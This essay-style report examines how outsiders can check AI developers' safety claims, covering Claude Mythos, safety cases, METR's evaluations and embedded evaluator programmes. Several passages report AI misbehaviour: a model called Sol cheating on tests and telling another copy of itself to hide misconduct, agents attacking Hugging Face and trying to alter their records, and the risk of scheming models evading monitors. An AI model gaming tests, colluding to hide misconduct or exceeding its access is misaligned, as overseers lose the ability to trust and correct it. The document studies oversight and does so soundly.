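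The people who ignored those warnings may have been rational, since a warning that is usually false justifies less effort than one that is usually true. They made a mistake if they discounted the warnings so much that they stayed in the path of a tornado. Forecasters can publish how often their warnings come true, which lets the public discount them by the right amount. There is no such record for warnings about AI, which are too few and too different from one another to give a meaningful rate.

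### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, so they could fix their products first. Anthropic reported thousands of flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. The model turned weaknesses in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship.

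That month, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie called this a highlight reel in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Anthropic had said that security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. Similar models find nearly every real flaw but also report plausible, nonexistent ones in code that is already fixed. A security company called Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. That suggests Mythos was less of an advance than it seemed, but it hardly reduces the danger, since attackers could use those models too. Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, and wanted independent audits and published performance figures so that nobody would have to rely on the company's word.

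Two months later, Anthropic added safeguards and put Mythos on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, accused the company of playing the media "like a fiddle". He pointed out that the world hadn't ended and that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the announcement. He also said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019, had been repeating the same "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

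The absence of a disaster is his weakest evidence. Anthropic had warned about what might happen if anyone could use Mythos without restrictions, and for those two months hardly anyone could, so the warning had not been tested. One would expect a calm spring if Mythos was harmless, but also if it was dangerous and the restrictions worked.

The quick release is a better point, because a company that wanted publicity would act this way, but so might a company that wanted to give software makers a head start while it built safeguards. To tell which it was, we would need to know how many of the flaws the 50 organisations had fixed by June, whether the safeguards stop determined attackers, and whether Anthropic had said in April what had to change before release. The rise in Anthropic's valuation shows that it benefited from the announcement, which is a reason to want that evidence, but it would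 also have benefited if the claim were true.

The claim that such models can break into well-defended systems looks stronger than it did in June. In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Neither case involved the public misusing a released model, so neither shows that Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos or wrong to release it.

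Marcus reminded his readers that he had told them not to panic. He was right that nothing terrible would happen in those two months, but everyone who had put the chance of a disaster at 5% also expected that outcome.

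## How can a safety claim be checked without trusting its maker?

Someone who doubts a developer's safety claim can ask to see the reasoning behind it, have outsiders test the model, or hold the developer to something it said in advance. These checks still require some trust, but usually only in a few of the developer's statements or in somebody else.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

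Imagine a developer that wants to let an AI agent sort a company's email, and has to show that the agent won't leak confidential messages. A very small safety case might have these parts:

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | If the agent tries to leak a message, its chance of success is below 1 in 1,000 |
| Setting | One email account, with no access to the web |
| First safeguard | The account's settings block at least 95% of attempts |
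| Evidence | Testers tried 60 times to get a message out and always failed |
| Second safeguard | A monitoring program catches at least 99% of leaks |
| Evidence | The program caught all 300 leaks that testers planted |
| Reasoning | 5% × 1% = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

The settings need 60 tests because, if they let through more than 5% of attempts, testers would have less than a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%). The same reasoning gives 300 tests for the monitoring program.

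A reader can find the weak point in this argument without trusting anyone. Multiplying the two figures assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the messages that get past the settings are also the ones the monitoring program misses, up to 1% of attempts could succeed, ten times the limit. The agent might also find a route that the testers never thought of. But the reader still has to trust somebody's report that the testers planted 300 leaks and that the program caught them all.

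OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documents before any developer continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

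The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures OpenAI wants such documents to cover. Developers would keep tamper-proof transcripts of their agents, track whether models recognise tests, and have serious alarms pause a training run automatically. OpenAI learned the value of these measures from the Hugging Face incident, when its agents tried to alter their records and its staff let a test continue after an alarm. The guidelines don't cover how a company uses a model internally or releases it to the public.

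OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. The reviewers it names are the company's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A safety case that only insiders read may improve the company's decisions, but it gives outsiders no argument to examine.

One AI safety researcher has argued that companies probably won't be able to make "high-assurance" safety cases, which would show that even very powerful AI is extremely unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. The researcher suggests a limit of 0.25% on that risk over a company's lifetime. If companies build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years, the researcher gives them less than a 20% chance of making such a case.

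One obstacle is protecting the model from hackers working for the most capable governments. Another is ruling out scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developer's aims while working against them. Even if all the available evidence looked favourable, the researcher might put the chance of scheming at 3%. Reducing that to 0.25% would take further evidence that is about 13 times as likely if the AI isn't scheming as if it is. The researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that methods for controlling an untrustworthy AI couldn't supply even a factor of 10 without too great a burden.

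These are one person's estimates, and a looser limit such as 5% would be easier to meet. The researcher also expects companies to go ahead without a safety case, because a pause of several years would leave them unable to compete. If so, voluntary commitments to produce safety cases won't stop a dangerous project. They could still be informative, since a developer that can't write a convincing argument for safety is asking people to take its word.

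METR, the outside nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has reviewed what Anthropic's risk reports said about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about its staff's use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence.

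METR saw a private version of the August report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A careful reader without METR's access could have questioned a small survey, but would have struggled to make the criticism about the threshold.

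### An independent test that couldn't settle the question

METR's best-known measure of an AI model is its time horizon. Researchers give the model software tasks that take skilled people different amounts of time, and estimate the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same set-up. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

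The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

The way testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester leaves those tasks out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below 20 hours under the first rule and above that under the other two.

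None of the rules for scoring cheating is obviously right. A model that cheats might also have been able to do the work, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with programming it never did, although finding a hidden answer takes a skill that matters for safety too.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Trusting METR's conclusion therefore still means relying partly on OpenAI.

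OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR said that it hadn't changed any conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to hide it. Sol had already told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. A fall in easy failures could mean that a developer has fixed them or that its models have become better at avoiding detection. METR thinks evaluators can't determine which from an ordinary test before release, and that they need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

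Tests also cover only the situations that testers set up. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves in other situations. Even honest, well-paid and fully independent testers face this problem.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. These evaluators could watch a model's training, read internal records and question staff, instead of testing only what a developer sends them.

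On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms, including these:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
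| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The programme gives evaluators much more access than they had for Sol, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that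 assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that METR had also wanted a broader study, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

The most serious gap may be that, as thezvi notes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check would be the most direct test of a promise like the one about computing power, but it would depend on staff being willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they thought the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).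 Either way, their former colleagues have a reason to be careful about what they say to Apollo.

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Reuters published *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in October, Anthropic had said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. OpenAI is running a limited pilot, but neither company has shown that it is providing everything it promised in September.

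### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

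METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that developers give it access to models and free use of them. An evaluator that needs this access for future reports has a reason not to offend the developers.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a fictional evaluator who is offered a job at four times his salary by the company he is assessing. He worries that he would lose the job and any future invitations if he wrote a critical report, so he writes a favourable one. Bak-Coleman argues that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, fails to catch pending job offers and can't stop companies from using future access as leverage. The story shows how pressure could work, but not that any real evaluator has given in to it. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports, which is some evidence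 that METR hasn't.

Control over publication may matter more than money. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Both companies had said in September that evaluators should have editorial independence. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

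Developers have legitimate secrets, such as training methods a rival could copy, but readers may need the same information to judge the danger. Apollo's agreement handles this fairly well. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers can then draw conclusions from the refusal, much as decision-makers in Milgrom and Roberts's model do from an interested party's silence.

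All these arrangements are voluntary. The audit duty in Illinois's SB 315 would stop developers from simply declining to be examined, while California's registry of auditors concerns who examines them. But compulsory audits don't by themselves make auditors independent. Large companies must have their accounts audited, yet they usually choose and pay the auditor. The public also needs to know what an auditor may see, whether it can publish unfavorable findings, and what happens to the developer if it does.

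### Predictions fixed in advance

A developer that publishes a prediction before a test risks being wrong, whereas one that explains the result afterwards can make almost any result sound expected. Suppose a developer predicts that outside testers will escape from its sandbox fewer than five times in 100 attempts. It might have a 90% chance of being right if it understands its sandbox and a 30% chance if it doesn't. A correct prediction would then triple the odds that it understands its sandbox. Saying afterwards that the sandbox performed as expected would barely change those odds, because the developer could say that whether or not it understood the sandbox.

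The developer has to make specific predictions and publish all of them in advance, or it could show only the correct ones. Somebody else should judge the results. If a prediction contains secrets, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text. When the developer later reveals the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

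Anthropic's current policy sets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress at two years of progress in one year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will compare progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that AI must be a plausible cause of the acceleration.

In early November 2026 Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its study of Anthropic, read the study and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Because the threshold has a definition, they are arguing about whether a number has reached two, when they could have argued indefinitely about what "dramatically" meant. METR's estimate is 1.9, with a range that extends well above and below two, so they can still disagree.

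A threshold is also hard to check if outsiders can't verify the measurement behind it. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI's capabilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It published its own models' past results to help establish a common measure. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that they are hard to compare between companies. Fixing a limit in advance wouldn't do much good if each developer measured for itself how close it was to that limit.

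### Promises that are expensive to break

If there is no penalty for breaking a promise, sincere and insincere companies can both make it, so it is very weak evidence of sincerity. The promise would be stronger evidence if the company had to deposit a billion dollars, which it would lose if it released a model without outside testing. Perhaps half of the companies that meant to test would agree to this, but only 5% of those that didn't. Agreeing would then multiply the odds that a company is sincere by ten.

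Altman's September promise of employee-like access had no such penalty, and OpenAI's terms two months later were narrower. Its decision that month to pause training and testing of its most capable models is better evidence, because a pause delays products whatever the company intended. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals.

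The public can't easily tell how much OpenAI gave up by pausing, or what it would have done without pressure. InfoCom reports that TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents. Anthropic delayed the early training of new models by six weeks and said this had nothing to do with any incident. If that is true, the delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pause of willingness to give something up, but the public has to take Anthropic's word for its reasons.

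Even a very expensive commitment is evidence only about a company's motives. A company that stops work for six weeks probably takes the danger seriously, but it might spend those weeks building safeguards that don't work. People still need a safety case or an outside test to judge the safeguards.

### Tracing one claim from a system card

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) cites an estimate from the system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models. The estimate is that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about 1.7 times as fast as before. This is a safety claim because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous faults.

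Readers can check part of the claim themselves by comparing how quickly outside testers' published scores for released models rose in two periods. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 17 points a year afterwards, the later rate would be 1.7 times the earlier one. But thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace. The evidence for a lasting acceleration comes largely from models that Anthropic hasn't released.

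METR examined that evidence during an 11-week study of Anthropic's research, with access to scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The system card's figure of 1.7 is within that range. METR also concluded that AI, rather than faster growth in the computing power used for training, caused most of the acceleration.

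Readers have to trust METR for much of this because they can't see the evidence it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had informed METR's conclusions about risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster.

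Readers have to take Anthropic's word for the rest. Anthropic supplied the scores for its unreleased models, using its own version of a public index, so readers must trust that it ran the tests properly and gave METR every relevant model. METR also reports that people using the best internal model feel about 12 times as productive. That figure relies even more on Anthropic's staff, because it comes from informal polls and interviews. Outsiders could check the scores by rerunning a random sample of the benchmarks on the unreleased models, without Anthropic having to publish anything about how it built them.
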